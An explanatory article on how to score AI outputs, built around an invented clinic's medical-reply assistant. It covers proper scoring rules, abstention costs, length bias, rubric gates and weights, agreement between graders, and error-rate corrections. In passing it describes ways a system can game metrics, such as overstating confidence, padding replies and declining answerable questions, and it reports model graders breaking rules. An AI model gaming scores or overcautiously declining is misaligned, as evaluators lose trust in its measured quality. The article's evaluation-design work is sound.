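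Suppose the clinic's assistant answers two questions, the first correctly and the second wrongly. If it states 90% confidence in both answers, its Brier score, where lower is better, is (0.1² + 0.9²)/2 = 0.41. If it states 90% for the first and 30% for the second, its score is (0.1² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.05. Always stating 50% would score 0.25, so the overconfident assistant does worse than one whose confidence carries no information.

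The squares are there for a reason. If an answer has a true probability p of being right and the system states f, the expected score is:

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on f, so the system gets its best expected score by stating f = p. If the true probability is 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and stating 100% gives 0.30. If the clinic used the absolute difference between f and o instead, the expected scores would be 0.42 and 0.30, and a system could improve its score by exaggerating. A scoring rule is called proper if the expected score is best when the stated probability is the true one.

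Moon notes that such rules are mixtures of penalty scores like the one above at different thresholds. The Brier score weights every threshold from 0 to 1 equally. If the clinic will only use a threshold of 75%, the penalty score at that threshold is more informative than the Brier score.

A system can get a good Brier score even if its answers are bad. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence gets a perfect result on calibration error, another measure of stated confidence. It would also get a perfect Brier score of 0, so the clinic has to report accuracy alongside the Brier score.

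### When declining is the mistake

If declining always earns 0, a useless assistant that declines every question can outscore a useful one that is slightly overconfident. Useful systems can also become too cautious. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a small test in which GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, when told to decline if unsure, stopped giving false answers but also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

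The clinic can charge for declining. If it costs a, answering pays when p − (1 − p) × L is greater than −a, which rearranges to:

p > (L − a) / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, deducting 0.2 for the nurse's time lowers the threshold from 75% to 70%. To keep it at 75%, the clinic has to raise the penalty to 3.8.

The right penalty also depends on the message. "A nurse will contact you" is a small inconvenience for someone who asks whether to take a tablet with food. The man with the tight chest may wait at home for the call, so the doctors class the same reply to him as a critical error.

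### Long answers

Awarding points per criterion can favour long replies, because each extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion and padding loses no points unless the rubric deducts them for it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of language models as graders of medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking on one set of questions and up to 3 places on a set of longer conversations.

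But longer answers may deserve their higher scores. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) also found that longer answers to the same question scored higher, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But across whole sets of answers from different writers, sets averaging about 230 characters per answer scored 0.875 and sets averaging about 520 scored 0.868. This is probably because a longer answer to a given question often covers more of the criteria, while a wordy style doesn't raise scores by itself. The two studies used different questions and graders, so a team has to check how length affects scores with its own.

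One check is to have the same system write shorter and longer answers to the same questions and measure how much the score rises with length. The team can then subtract that effect. A simple version, in which b is the rise in score per extra word, is:

Adjusted score = score − b × (length − reference length)

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a similar length adjustment, which draws on a method from HealthBench Professional. An answer of the reference length keeps its score, a longer one loses some and a shorter one gains. The adjusted score can't fall below 0, and an answer with a safety-critical error stays at 0 however short it is. The adjusted score has no upper limit, so a short, complete answer can score more than 1. The benchmark reports the adjusted scores alongside the originals.

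Suppose the invented clinic sets the reference length at 80 words and finds that b is 0.001. The adjustment lowers the score of a 180-word reply from 0.90 to 0.80 and raises that of a 60-word reply from 0.84 to 0.86, so the shorter reply now ranks higher. Before accepting this change, the doctors should read the longer reply to see what its extra 120 words add. The adjustment is appropriate if those words are repetition, but it wrongly removes credit if they explain which side effects need urgent care.

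## Combining grades into one score

After grading, the invented clinic has one grade per criterion for every draft. It has to combine these grades across the criteria within a draft, across the drafts in the test set, and across repeated runs on the same message, since the assistant may write a different reply each time. The rule it chooses at any of these levels can change which system scores highest.

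If nobody writes down the rule for combining grades, the grader will supply one. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to a question about how to get to a campus. The first names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The second picks one option and stays within 12 words. Each meets two of the rubric's four criteria, and the rubric has no weights, so it doesn't determine which answer is better. If naming two options and mentioning the cost have weights of 0.35 each, and the other criteria 0.15 each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin.

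The researchers then gave six open language models the results of such comparisons on five criteria. The instructions told the models not to name a winner when each answer was better on at least one criterion, and banned majority voting. The models still named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such cases. In 577 instances a model chose the same answer after the researchers swapped the order, and that answer always won on more criteria. Three models with step-by-step reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements. But reasoning can't replace a missing rule. When the rubric didn't explain how to settle conflicts between criteria, in 29.8% of 400 cases GPT-6.1-sol chose a winner without stating the trade-off it had assumed.

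### Rules for a single reply

The clinic's doctors write a rubric for replies to the man with the tight chest. A reply earns 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance now. It earns 3 points for each of the following: telling him not to drive himself, explaining why this is urgent, saying what to do if he gets worse while waiting, and saying that the clinic will deal with his prescription separately. The maximum score is 22.

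The clinic could use any of these rules:

- **Weighted sum:** divide the points earned by the points available, as before.
- **Gate:** multiply the weighted sum by 1 if the reply meets the essential condition and by 0 if it doesn't.
- **All-or-nothing group:** award a group's points only if the reply meets every criterion in the group.
- **Product:** multiply the grades together, s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ, where each grade s can be anything from 0 to 1.
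- **Strict priority:** compare replies one criterion at a time in order of importance, as with severity classes.

| Rule | All the advice, no ambulance | Ambulance, no advice | Ambulance and three pieces of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 12/22 | 10/22 | 19/22 |
| Gate on the ambulance | 0 | 10/22 | 19/22 |
| Same gate, advice as an all-or-nothing group | 0 | 10/22 | 10/22 |
| All five criteria as one group | 0 | 0 | 0 |
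| Product | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict priority, ambulance first | Third | Second | First |

The reply that could leave the man at home with a heart attack gets the higher weighted sum. It would also win a majority vote, by four criteria to one. With the gate, the other reply ranks higher.

The doctors could instead raise the weight of the ambulance criterion to 13, so that the safer reply wins by 13/25 to 12/25. That ranks this pair correctly, but the dangerous reply still earns 48%, and good replies to other patients can make up for it in the average. Lonkar proves that every weighted average has this weakness. Suppose one system always fails a critical criterion that carries a share w of the total weight, and is perfect on everything else. It scores 1 − w, so it beats a system that scores b on every criterion whenever b is less than 1 − w. With a weight of 13/25, a system that never mentions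 an ambulance but is otherwise perfect would score 0.48 and beat one that meets each criterion 45% of the time.

A weighted sum is still the best choice when the doctors would accept one criterion in exchange for another, since every improvement raises the score. A gate suits a condition whose failure nothing else can make up for. An all-or-nothing group suits items that are useless without each other, such as the name of a drug and its dose. A product suits graded conditions whose shortfalls make each other worse, but it falls quickly. For example, five grades of 0.9 average 0.9, but their product is 0.59. Strict priority has the same drawbacks here as for severity classes. Anthropic mentions a weighted total with a threshold, a rule that every grader must pass the output, and a mixture of the two.

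A gate can cap the score instead of reducing it to zero. The clinic could cap a reply without the ambulance at 5/22, which would rank it above an empty reply but below any reply that includes the ambulance. In *Graph-Structured Rubrics*, Chen, Mu and colleagues (2026) convert each rubric into a fixed sequence of calculations, which can include caps and vetoes, before anyone sees a reply. A language model grades the criteria, and a program does the calculations. On four datasets, the resulting scores exactly matched the reference scores 0.6 to 6.8 percentage points more often than those from a standard method in which a model gives one overall score. They also matched more often than a weighted average did. On one dataset, though, their correlation with the reference scores was lower than the standard method's.

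### What a gate hides

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tests whether models recognise what kind of problem they have been given. Each of its 223 tasks has some mandatory criteria, and failing any of them reduces the score to zero. In one task, a manager wants a performance plan for an employee, and the documents reveal that the employee is a protected whistleblower. A model that doesn't notice this has solved the wrong problem, even if the plan is well written. The best of 16 models met all the mandatory criteria on 27.9% of tasks.

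Outputs that scored zero still met about half of the other criteria. Without the gate, those points would have made polished but misguided work look half right. But the gate also gives a model that nearly understood the problem the same score as one that wrote nothing. The average also combines the ability to pass the gate with the ability to produce good work. Models that passed all scored about 83% on quality, so the overall scores mainly reflected how often each model passed. A team that uses a gate should therefore report both its pass rate and the average quality of the outputs that pass.

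Gates also magnify grading mistakes. If a grader overlooks the ambulance in an otherwise perfect reply, the weighted sum falls from 22/22 to 12/22, but the gated score falls to zero. Requiring an output to meet every criterion makes each one a gate. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, calculate that if each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of correct outputs, and the mistakes are independent, only about 60% of correct outputs (0.95¹⁰) will pass, even though no single check would look faulty.

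Allowing one failed check would raise that figure to about 91%. In the researchers' test, on reports about security weaknesses in computer systems, this change raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%. Most of the wrongful failures occurred because the checklist, written by a language model, included checks for things the task hadn't asked for, such as recommended repairs. Removing those checks would have been a better remedy. Allowing any one check to fail would also be dangerous for the clinic, because the failed check could be the one about the ambulance. The doctors could instead allow one failure only among the four pieces of advice.

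To find the checks that cause the trouble, Asgari and colleagues divide the blame for each failed output equally among the checks it failed. If a correct draft fails three checks, each check gets a third of the blame. This is the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint result among its contributors. The shares are equal because, if someone applied the checks in random order, each of the three would be equally likely to be the first to fail the draft and so decide the result. The check with the most blame across all the correct drafts is the one to rewrite first. The same totals for flawed drafts show how much each check helps to catch errors.

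### Gates in three published designs

Lonkar's proposal for systems that read financial documents applies gates to a whole system instead of a single output. A bank statement can have thousands of characters, and a system that drops one minus sign may have an excellent character score while turning a payment of 480,000 into a receipt. Lonkar therefore sets a separate limit for each kind of critical error, such as wrong amounts, signs, currencies or account numbers:

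Pass = [overall score ≥ minimum] × [error rate 1 ≤ limit 1] × [error rate 2 ≤ limit 2] × …

Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a system scores 96% when the minimum is 90%, but gets 0.4% of signs wrong when the limit is 0.1%. The product is 1 × 0 = 0, so the system fails. The weighted score then ranks only the systems that pass. Lonkar would compare each limit with a cautious upper estimate of the error rate, not just the measured rate. The mathematics is sound, but Lonkar reports no tests on real systems, so there is no evidence yet of how many useful systems these gates would reject.

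In other designs, the gate applies to the amount of content in a reply. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, present 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. A reply that meets s criteria gets no credit if s is below a minimum k, and partial credit from there:

Credit = max(0, s − k + 1) / (30 − k + 1)

A reply must meet at least 10 of the 30 criteria to score above 0. One that meets 10 gets 1/21 (about 5%), one that meets 20 gets 11/21 (52%) and one that meets all 30 gets 100%. To set this minimum, the researchers had physicians write replies to 285 cases and other physicians grade them. These replies met an average of 10.19 criteria, but the median was 9, so at least half of them would have scored 0.

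The best model, GPT-5.2, met 52.1% of the criteria on average but scored only 32.9%. The formula lowers almost every score, so this gap doesn't show that many of its replies fell short of the minimum. A model with the same average whose replies all reached the minimum would score 31.6%. The gate's effect is clearer in the 2,608 replies, out of 27,500 from all 11 models, that met 8 or 9 criteria and got no credit. Because all the criteria count equally, a reply can reach the minimum without meeting the most important one, so the clinic would still need a separate gate for the ambulance criterion.

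Self-driving cars have scores that combine multiplication with a weighted average. *NAVSIM* (2024) describes a benchmark that simulates four seconds of the route a planner has chosen:

Score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each term lies between 0 and 1. If a car makes 80% of the progress it safely could, keeps a safe distance in time from other vehicles and fails the comfort test, the weighted average is (4 + 5 + 0)/12 = 0.75. If the car is at fault in a collision with a pedestrian, the first term and the whole score are 0. If it hits a static object instead, the first term is 0.5 and the score is 0.375. The weights inside the brackets mattered less, since giving the three terms equal weights did not change the order of the top three entries in the benchmark's 2024 competition.

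The second version, from *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025), has four multiplied terms and five averaged ones. It ignores a violation if the human driver in the original recording committed the same one, because the driver may have had to cross into the opposite lane to pass an obstacle, or the map may have been wrong. This keeps faulty labels from triggering a gate, but Cao and colleagues concede that it could hide real failures, since people don't always drive safely. The clinic would make a similar mistake if it excused the assistant for missing any emergency that a nurse had also missed.

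Cao and colleagues also compared ways to combine the scores for two consecutive stretches of driving. Across 83 planners, multiplied scores agreed better with scores from a longer simulation than averaged scores did. This is some evidence for multiplication, but the longer simulation's score also multiplies penalties, which made some agreement likely in any case.

### Why equal weights can have unequal effects

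If a grader scores on a scale instead of giving a yes or no, a criterion's influence on the combined score depends on the grader as well as on the criterion's weight.

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies graders that score each criterion by how much more probable "Yes" is than "No" as their answer, on a logarithmic scale. The paper defines a criterion's gain as the average score of the outputs that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. A grader might give near-certain answers about whether a draft contains the clinic's telephone number, for a gain of 20, but much less certain answers about whether it is polite or clear, for a gain of 2 each. With equal weights, the telephone number has ten times as much influence on the combined score as politeness.

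Let R be the average score of a draft over K criteria. The difference between drafts i and j has three parts:

Rᵢ − Rⱼ = B + G + E

- **B, the base signal,** is the average gain × (criteria met by i − criteria met by j) / K. It favours the draft that meets more criteria, provided that the average gain is positive.
- **G, the gain imbalance,** is the sum of (gain − average gain) × (Yᵢ − Yⱼ) over all the criteria, divided by K. Y is 1 if the draft meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. This part favours the draft that meets the high-gain criteria.
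- **E, the residual,** is the difference that remains because individual scores deviate from the grader's usual score for a met or unmet criterion.

Suppose draft i is polite and clear but lacks the telephone number, and draft j has only the telephone number. The gain is 20 for including the telephone number and 2 each for politeness and clarity, so the average gain is (20 + 2 + 2)/3 = 8. B is 8 × (2 − 1)/3 = 2.67, which favours i. G is [(2 − 8) + (2 − 8) − (20 − 8)]/3 = −8, which favours j. If the residual is zero, the total is 2.67 − 8 = −5.33, so draft j wins by 5.33 although it meets fewer criteria.

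When Fan and colleagues rescaled the scores to give every criterion the same gain, the ranking got worse in most of their settings. They rescaled using the true answers, which a team wouldn't normally have. With Mistral-7B as the grader on the PointRubric dataset, the share of output groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26%.

Rescaling removes G but can enlarge E. If the grader's scores vary by 3 points either way on every criterion, dividing by the gain reduces this variation to 0.15 for the telephone number but only to 1.5 for politeness. That is larger than the gap between a polite and an impolite draft, which is now 1. The imbalance can also help, when the better draft meets the high-gain criteria. Before rescaling, the grader ordered 99.00% of pairs correctly when G favoured the better output and 86.44% when it favoured the worse one.

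Limiting extreme scores worked better. The researchers split the scores for each group of outputs into a low and a high cluster, took the median of each, and moved any score below the lower median or above the higher one to that median. This raised the share of perfectly ranked groups from 75.30% to 77.22% with Mistral-7B, and from 84.89% to 85.37% with the stronger Qwen3.6-27B.

Using the dataset's own importance weights helped in four of ten settings and hurt in four. This is weak evidence against such weights, because the "true" ranking in the test was an unweighted count of the criteria each output met, so a weighted score had little chance of reproducing it better than an unweighted one.

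The clinic's graders answer yes or no, so if they are accurate, every criterion has a gain of 1. But yes-or-no grades produce many ties. With Mistral-7B, yes-or-no grading ranked only 31.41% of the PointRubric groups perfectly, partly because a tie between unequal outputs counted as an error. Ties matter less for deciding whether a draft is acceptable than for training.

### From single replies to a test set

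The next step is usually to take a plain mean, which can be calculated in more than one way. *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of research assistants, divides the points earned on each task by the points available and then averages the results, so a task with many criteria counts no more than a task with few. The alternative is to pool the criteria from all tasks and calculate the share that were met. If one draft meets 10 of 20 criteria and another meets 5 of 5, the mean per draft is 75% but the pooled result is 60%. The clinic uses the mean per draft because each draft goes to one patient.

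Evaluators have to apply gates to each reply before averaging the scores. If one reply to an emergency earns all 22 points and another earns none, the average gated score is (1 + 0)/2 = 50%. Averaging first would give 25%, the 50% rate of ambulance referrals multiplied by the 50% average rubric score. *PlanWAM* (2026), a paper on a driving planner, warns that putting the average of each component into the NAVSIM formula doesn't necessarily reproduce the average NAVSIM score.

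If the rubric deducts points for faults, the team also has to decide whether a reply can score below zero. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) keeps negative scores. Raising them to zero would make a useless reply and a harmful one affect the mean equally.

A mean can also hide a group of patients whom the system serves badly. Suppose the clinic compares two versions of its assistant on 500 messages, of which 40 come from parents writing about a child:

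| Version | Adults' own messages | Messages about children | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 437 of 460 acceptable (95%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 90.6% |
| D | 405 of 460 acceptable (88%) | 35 of 40 (87.5%) | 88.0% |

C has the higher mean, but most of its replies about children are unacceptable. If the clinic compared the versions by their worst group, D would win by 87.5% to 40%. Comparing worst groups is a good way to decide when each group is entitled to adequate service, but it ignores improvements in other groups, and figures from small groups are unreliable. With 40 messages, the 95% margin of error around 40% is about ±15 percentage points. A team that divides its data into dozens of groups will also find one that looks bad by chance. The clinic therefore chooses its groups before the test and reports the size of each.

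Real results can differ as much between kinds of task. In Zheng and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2's overall score of 32.9% combined 42.0% for extracting information from clinical documents with 19.4% for interpreting scans and tissue samples. A hospital that wanted help with scans would learn little from the overall figure.

Sometimes the worst results don't belong to any group that the team defined. Tail loss measures them by averaging the loss over the worst replies, such as the worst 1%. It can rank systems differently from mean loss, as it does for A and B, the two systems that the clinic compared earlier. With weights of 1, 5 and 10 for minor, major and critical errors, A has the lower mean loss, at 0.190 per reply against 0.200 for B. But the worst 10 of A's 1,000 replies contain two critical errors and eight major ones, so its tail loss is (2 × 10 + 8 × 5)/10 = 6. B's worst 10 replies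 are all major errors, so its tail loss is 5.

Tail loss still depends on the weights and on very few replies. If the tail is wide, it can also hide one critical error among several lesser ones. The clinic keeps its separate limit on critical errors and uses tail loss to compare systems that meet it.

### Repeated runs on the same message

A system that gives a good reply once may give a bad one the next time. Anthropic distinguishes two ways to combine the results of k runs. One is the probability that at least one run succeeds, written pass@k. The other is the probability that all of them do, written pass^k. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others:

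- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- pass^k = pᵏ

If a system succeeds on 75% of runs, the chance of at least one success in three runs is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and the chance of three successes is 0.75³, or about 42%. The first measure suits a programmer who can run several suggested fixes and keep one that works. The second suits a service that users expect to work every time, and Anthropic recommends it particularly for customer-facing systems.

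Getting at least one success from several attempts is useful only if someone can recognise which attempt succeeded. If the clinic's assistant offered the nurse three drafts, she would have to read them all and pick the right one, which would take much of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

The team should calculate these figures for each message before averaging them. An assistant with an average success rate of 75% could succeed three times in four on every message, in which case it would get 42% of messages right three times in a row. It could also always succeed on three-quarters of the messages and always fail on the rest, which would raise that 42% to 75%. Failures in the first case are unpredictable, but in the second the clinic might avoid them by sending the messages that always fail straight to a nurse.

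The invented clinic runs each test message three times. For tone and completeness, it averages the three scores, because an occasional clumsy draft wastes only a little of the nurse's time. For emergencies, it counts a message as a failure if any of the three drafts doesn't mention an ambulance, because a patient will receive only one reply and nobody can know in advance which.

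## Checking that graders apply the criteria correctly

The invented clinic's final test has 500 messages with three drafts for each, which is too many for its doctors to read. A program and a language model will do most of the grading, and any mistakes they make will affect the score. The clinic therefore has to find out how often each grader is wrong before it calculates the score.

| Grader | When to use it | How to check it |
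|---|---|---|
| Code | A program can settle the criterion from the text, such as a length limit | Run it on replies with known verdicts, including correct ones in unusual forms |
| People | The criterion needs expertise, or the clinic needs trusted grades to check the other graders | Have two people grade the same replies independently |
| Language model | The criterion needs judgement, and there are more replies than people can read | Compare its verdicts with the experts', separately for each severity class |

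Code grades the same answer the same way every time, and people can read the rule it follows, but the rule can be wrong. Dhole and colleagues had a model write scoring programs for medical answers, and one program listed a maximum score of 20 points although its parts added up to 19. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark question about the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), which equals the reference answer of √6P/18, but the benchmark's program gave it no credit.

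The clinic's check for its telephone number could fail in the same way if a draft leaves out the spaces. Sometimes the simplest remedy is to change the question. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked for numbers instead of formulas in *TheoPhysEval*, a test of 50 unpublished physics problems. A program could then compare the answers without a language model having to judge whether two formulas matched.

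### Two people, the same replies

To check human graders, the clinic has two doctors grade the same drafts without seeing each other's verdicts or the model's. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar procedure for reviewing programming tasks. Five engineers judged each task from its instructions, tests and reference solution before seeing an automated analysis, and they escalated disagreements for further review. Settling disagreements this way is called adjudication. The clinic keeps the doctors' original grades as well as the settled ones, because agreement after a discussion is weak evidence of how reliably one doctor grades alone.

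Suppose the doctors look for missed emergencies in 100 drafts:

| | Doctor B flags it | Doctor B passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A flags it | 2 | 3 |
| Doctor A passes it | 3 | 92 |

They agree on 94 drafts, which sounds excellent. But each doctor flags only 5% of the drafts, so they would agree on most of them even if they flagged drafts at random. Both would flag 0.05 × 0.05 of the drafts and both would pass 0.95 × 0.95, for a total of 90.5%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the doctors get beyond that:

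Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

The low figure reflects a real problem. At least one doctor flagged eight drafts, and they agreed about only two of those.

Kappa also depends on how common the error is. If both doctors had flagged 47 drafts and both had passed 47, they would still have agreed on 94%, but kappa would be 0.88. Using one pass mark for kappa across all criteria therefore makes little sense. Kappa is also unstable here because so few drafts were flagged. If Doctor B had flagged one more of the drafts that only Doctor A flagged, kappa would rise to 0.52. The clinic should report all four counts alongside kappa.

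### When the experts still disagree

To find out whether a disagreement is about wording or medicine, the clinic can ask both doctors to explain in their own words what the criterion requires. If their explanations differ, the criterion is vague. If they give the same explanation and agree about the patient's symptoms but still reach different verdicts, they disagree about medicine. For example, if a 70-year-old patient writes that she felt dizzy for a minute yesterday and is fine now, one doctor would see her the same day and the other would send her to hospital.

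The clinic could ask more doctors and follow the majority. This is quick, but the result doesn't show whether the vote was unanimous or three to two. A panel can instead discuss the case and write a rule for similar ones. That takes longer, and a senior doctor may dominate the discussion, but the nurses get a consistent policy. The clinic uses a panel for possible emergencies and a majority vote for matters such as tone.

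It can also record the spread of views, for example that three of five doctors would accept a draft. This is particularly useful for checking a model grader, since agreeing with two of the five doctors is a less serious error than giving a verdict that none of them would give. Leaving disputed drafts out of the check would make the grader look better than it is, because disputed drafts are often hard to grade.

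### How well models grade single criteria

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests models as graders on 3,486 yes-or-no judgements. For each one, the grader sees an instruction, a model's response and one criterion, and decides whether the response meets the criterion. To find difficult cases, the researchers had four models grade whole checklists and discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The same four models then graded the remaining criteria one at a time, and the cases on which they agreed became the easy set. DeepSeek-R1 and o3 reviewed the rest, and the cases on which those two agreed became the hard set.

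The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a grader's accuracy on criteria that responses met and its accuracy on criteria they didn't meet. Guessing would score 50%.

| Grader | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not tested | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | Not tested | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not tested | 83.0% |
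| o3 | Not tested | 84.8% |

o3's first place means little, because o3 helped to set the correct answers. Two people who labelled a sample of 160 cases agreed with the benchmark's labels 85% of the time (kappa 0.70), so small differences near the top aren't informative either. These models also date from 2025 or earlier, and they would do better on ordinary criteria, since the researchers discarded the ones that all four models found easy. But the results do show that a widely used grader can be close to guessing on the cases where graders disagree.

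The way a team asks for grades also affects the results. GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% when it graded one criterion per request and 70.4% when it graded a whole checklist at once, explaining its reasoning first in both cases. In another comparison, three models graded identical responses. The scores they gave ranged from 55% to 80% when they graded whole checklists without giving reasons, and from 62% to 74% when they graded single criteria with reasons. Grading single criteria costs more, because a reply with ten criteria needs ten requests, but the clinic can afford it for a test of this size.

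*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether graders could choose the better of two responses in 1,147 pairs, which is a different skill, so its results aren't accuracy rates for single criteria. The best accuracy was about 58% with rubrics written by models and about 85% with rubrics written by people. Seven models tested with both kinds of rubric were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with the human-written ones, which is a good reason for the clinic's doctors to keep writing the criteria.

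Some errors remained even with good rubrics. In one case, the rubric required complete replacement code. The grader noted that one response failed to meet this requirement but still chose it because it explained the problem better. The clinic can prevent this by having the model grade each criterion and a program apply the gates and weights.

Zhang and colleagues included pairs in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone, because these features can mislead a grader. Their accuracy figures are therefore probably lower than a grader would get on ordinary pairs. The clinic can test for the same biases by adding repetition, headings or a more confident tone to drafts the doctors have graded, without changing the advice. If the model's verdict on the medical criteria changes, the model is responding to style.

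### Checking the model by severity class

The clinic's doctors now grade 500 drafts from the development messages, chosen to include many faulty ones, and compare their verdicts with the model's. For a faulty draft, the model is right if it flags the error.

| Doctors' verdict | Drafts | Model is right | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 400 | 388 | 97% |
| Minor error | 70 | 60 | 86% |
| Major error | 25 | 19 | 76% |
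| Critical error | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| All drafts | 500 | 468 | 94% |

Overall agreement was 94%, but the model missed four of the five critical errors. Missing the fifth as well would have lowered overall agreement by only 0.2 percentage points.

Five drafts are too few for a reliable estimate, so the clinic needs more examples of critical errors. It can look for them in drafts from early versions of the assistant, or have a doctor delete the ambulance instruction from good replies. Pan and colleagues avoided manufactured failures because these may not resemble the ones that systems produce, so the clinic reports results for real and manufactured errors separately. In the meantime, the doctors can grade all the drafts for urgent messages themselves instead of relying on the model. If 5% of the test messages are urgent, as in the clinic's old messages, they will have about 75 drafts to grade,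 for 25 messages.

A grader that works on one system's replies may do worse on another's. Zheng and colleagues allowed for this when they trained a small model to grade medical answers as physicians would. They kept the answers of 11 systems out of its training, then tested it on 82,500 grading decisions about those answers. The clinic should likewise recheck its grader when it changes the assistant.

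### Correcting an error rate for the grader's mistakes

A team that knows its grader's sensitivity and specificity can correct the reported error rate. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of faulty drafts that the grader flags. In the clinic's check, the grader flagged 80 of the 100 faulty drafts, so its sensitivity is 80%. Specificity is the share of sound drafts that the grader passes, which is 97% here.

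If the true error rate is r, the grader correctly flags a share r × sensitivity of all the replies and wrongly flags (1 − r) × (1 − specificity). The observed error rate is the sum of the two. Solving for r gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

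Suppose the model flags 25 of 500 drafts, or 5%. The estimated share of faulty drafts is then (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.77, or about 2.6%. That is about 13 faulty drafts, of which the model flagged about 10, so the other 15 flagged drafts were probably sound. When errors are rare, most flags can be false alarms even at a specificity of 97%.

The corrected figure looks more precise than it is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate a 95% confidence interval that accounts for random variation in both the test and the expert-graded sample. For the clinic, the interval runs from 0 to about 6%, so the true error rate could plausibly be zero or higher than the 5% observed. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the size of the test and the estimate of specificity. Grading additional sound drafts would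 narrow the interval more than grading additional faulty ones, but the doctors still need faulty drafts to find out which errors the model misses.

The formula can also give impossible estimates. It would have given −1.3% if the model had flagged only 2% of the drafts. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, warn that negative estimates are common, and that the usual method treats sensitivity and specificity as known when they are estimates too. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that no correction is possible if a grader is as likely to flag a sound reply as a faulty one, because the denominator is then zero.

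A denominator close to zero is almost as bad. If the grader catches only 20% of critical errors and its specificity is still 97%, the denominator for critical errors is 0.17. Dividing by 0.17 magnifies any mistake in the observed rate nearly six times, so the clinic can't correct for a grader this weak with arithmetic.

The correction assumes the grader makes mistakes at the same rate on the test drafts as on the drafts the doctors graded. Sensitivity depends on the mix of errors, so the 80% figure would be too high for a test with a larger share of critical errors. Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when the proportion of faulty replies changes, provided the grader's mistakes depend only on whether a reply is correct. They also assume that the experts agree or have settled their differences.

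Comparing two systems is riskier. Suppose both have a true error rate of 2.6%, but the model's specificity is 97% on the first system's replies and 94% on the second's, perhaps because the second has an unfamiliar style. If the clinic uses 97% for both, the second system's corrected error rate is 6.4%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such differences on questions from a standard benchmark. When Gemma 4 31B graded biology answers, the denominator was 0.18 for answers by a smaller Gemma model and 0.53 for answers by a Qwen model. Mistral Large also graded the Gemma answers less reliably, so bias towards its own model family can't fully explain Gemma's result. Using one set of corrections for both systems in biology could produce a confident estimate that the worse system is better. In mathematics, Gemma's two denominators were almost equal. Fiedler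 recommends calculating the denominator for each system and reporting the difference, with confidence intervals, before trusting a shared correction.

### When the answer key is wrong

All these checks treat the experts' answers as correct. As systems improve, mistakes in the reference answers account for a growing share of apparent errors. Suppose 5 of 100 reference answers are wrong, and a system never gives the same wrong answer. A system that is right 60% of the time will be marked wrong on about 43 questions, including 3 it answered correctly. A system that is right 98% of the time will be marked wrong on about 7, including 5 it answered correctly.

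Chandra and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of their 50 problems, but they had at first thought that it made errors in several more. When they consulted the experts who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and the model's answer matched the corrected one in every such case. After the final runs, they also found two problems that didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so they changed the answer key to accept each convention the systems had chosen.

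Physicists working with Ansari and colleagues reviewed 308 apparent errors from six benchmarks. The error came from the question or the reference answer in 194 cases, the grader in 95 and the model in 19. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 condensed-matter problems, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% after the physicists corrected the materials. This is one of the study's cleaner comparisons because they kept 49 of the 50 problems and used the same grader before and after.

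Such faults can also distort comparisons between systems. On PHYBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro originally led GPT-5.6-Sol by 20 percentage points, but after the corrections they were almost level, at 89.9% and 90.2%. The audit probably favoured GPT-5.6-Sol slightly, because on four of the benchmarks, including PHYBench, the physicists reviewed only questions that model had failed on every attempt, and removed the faulty ones. They also could not find wrong answers that the graders had marked correct.

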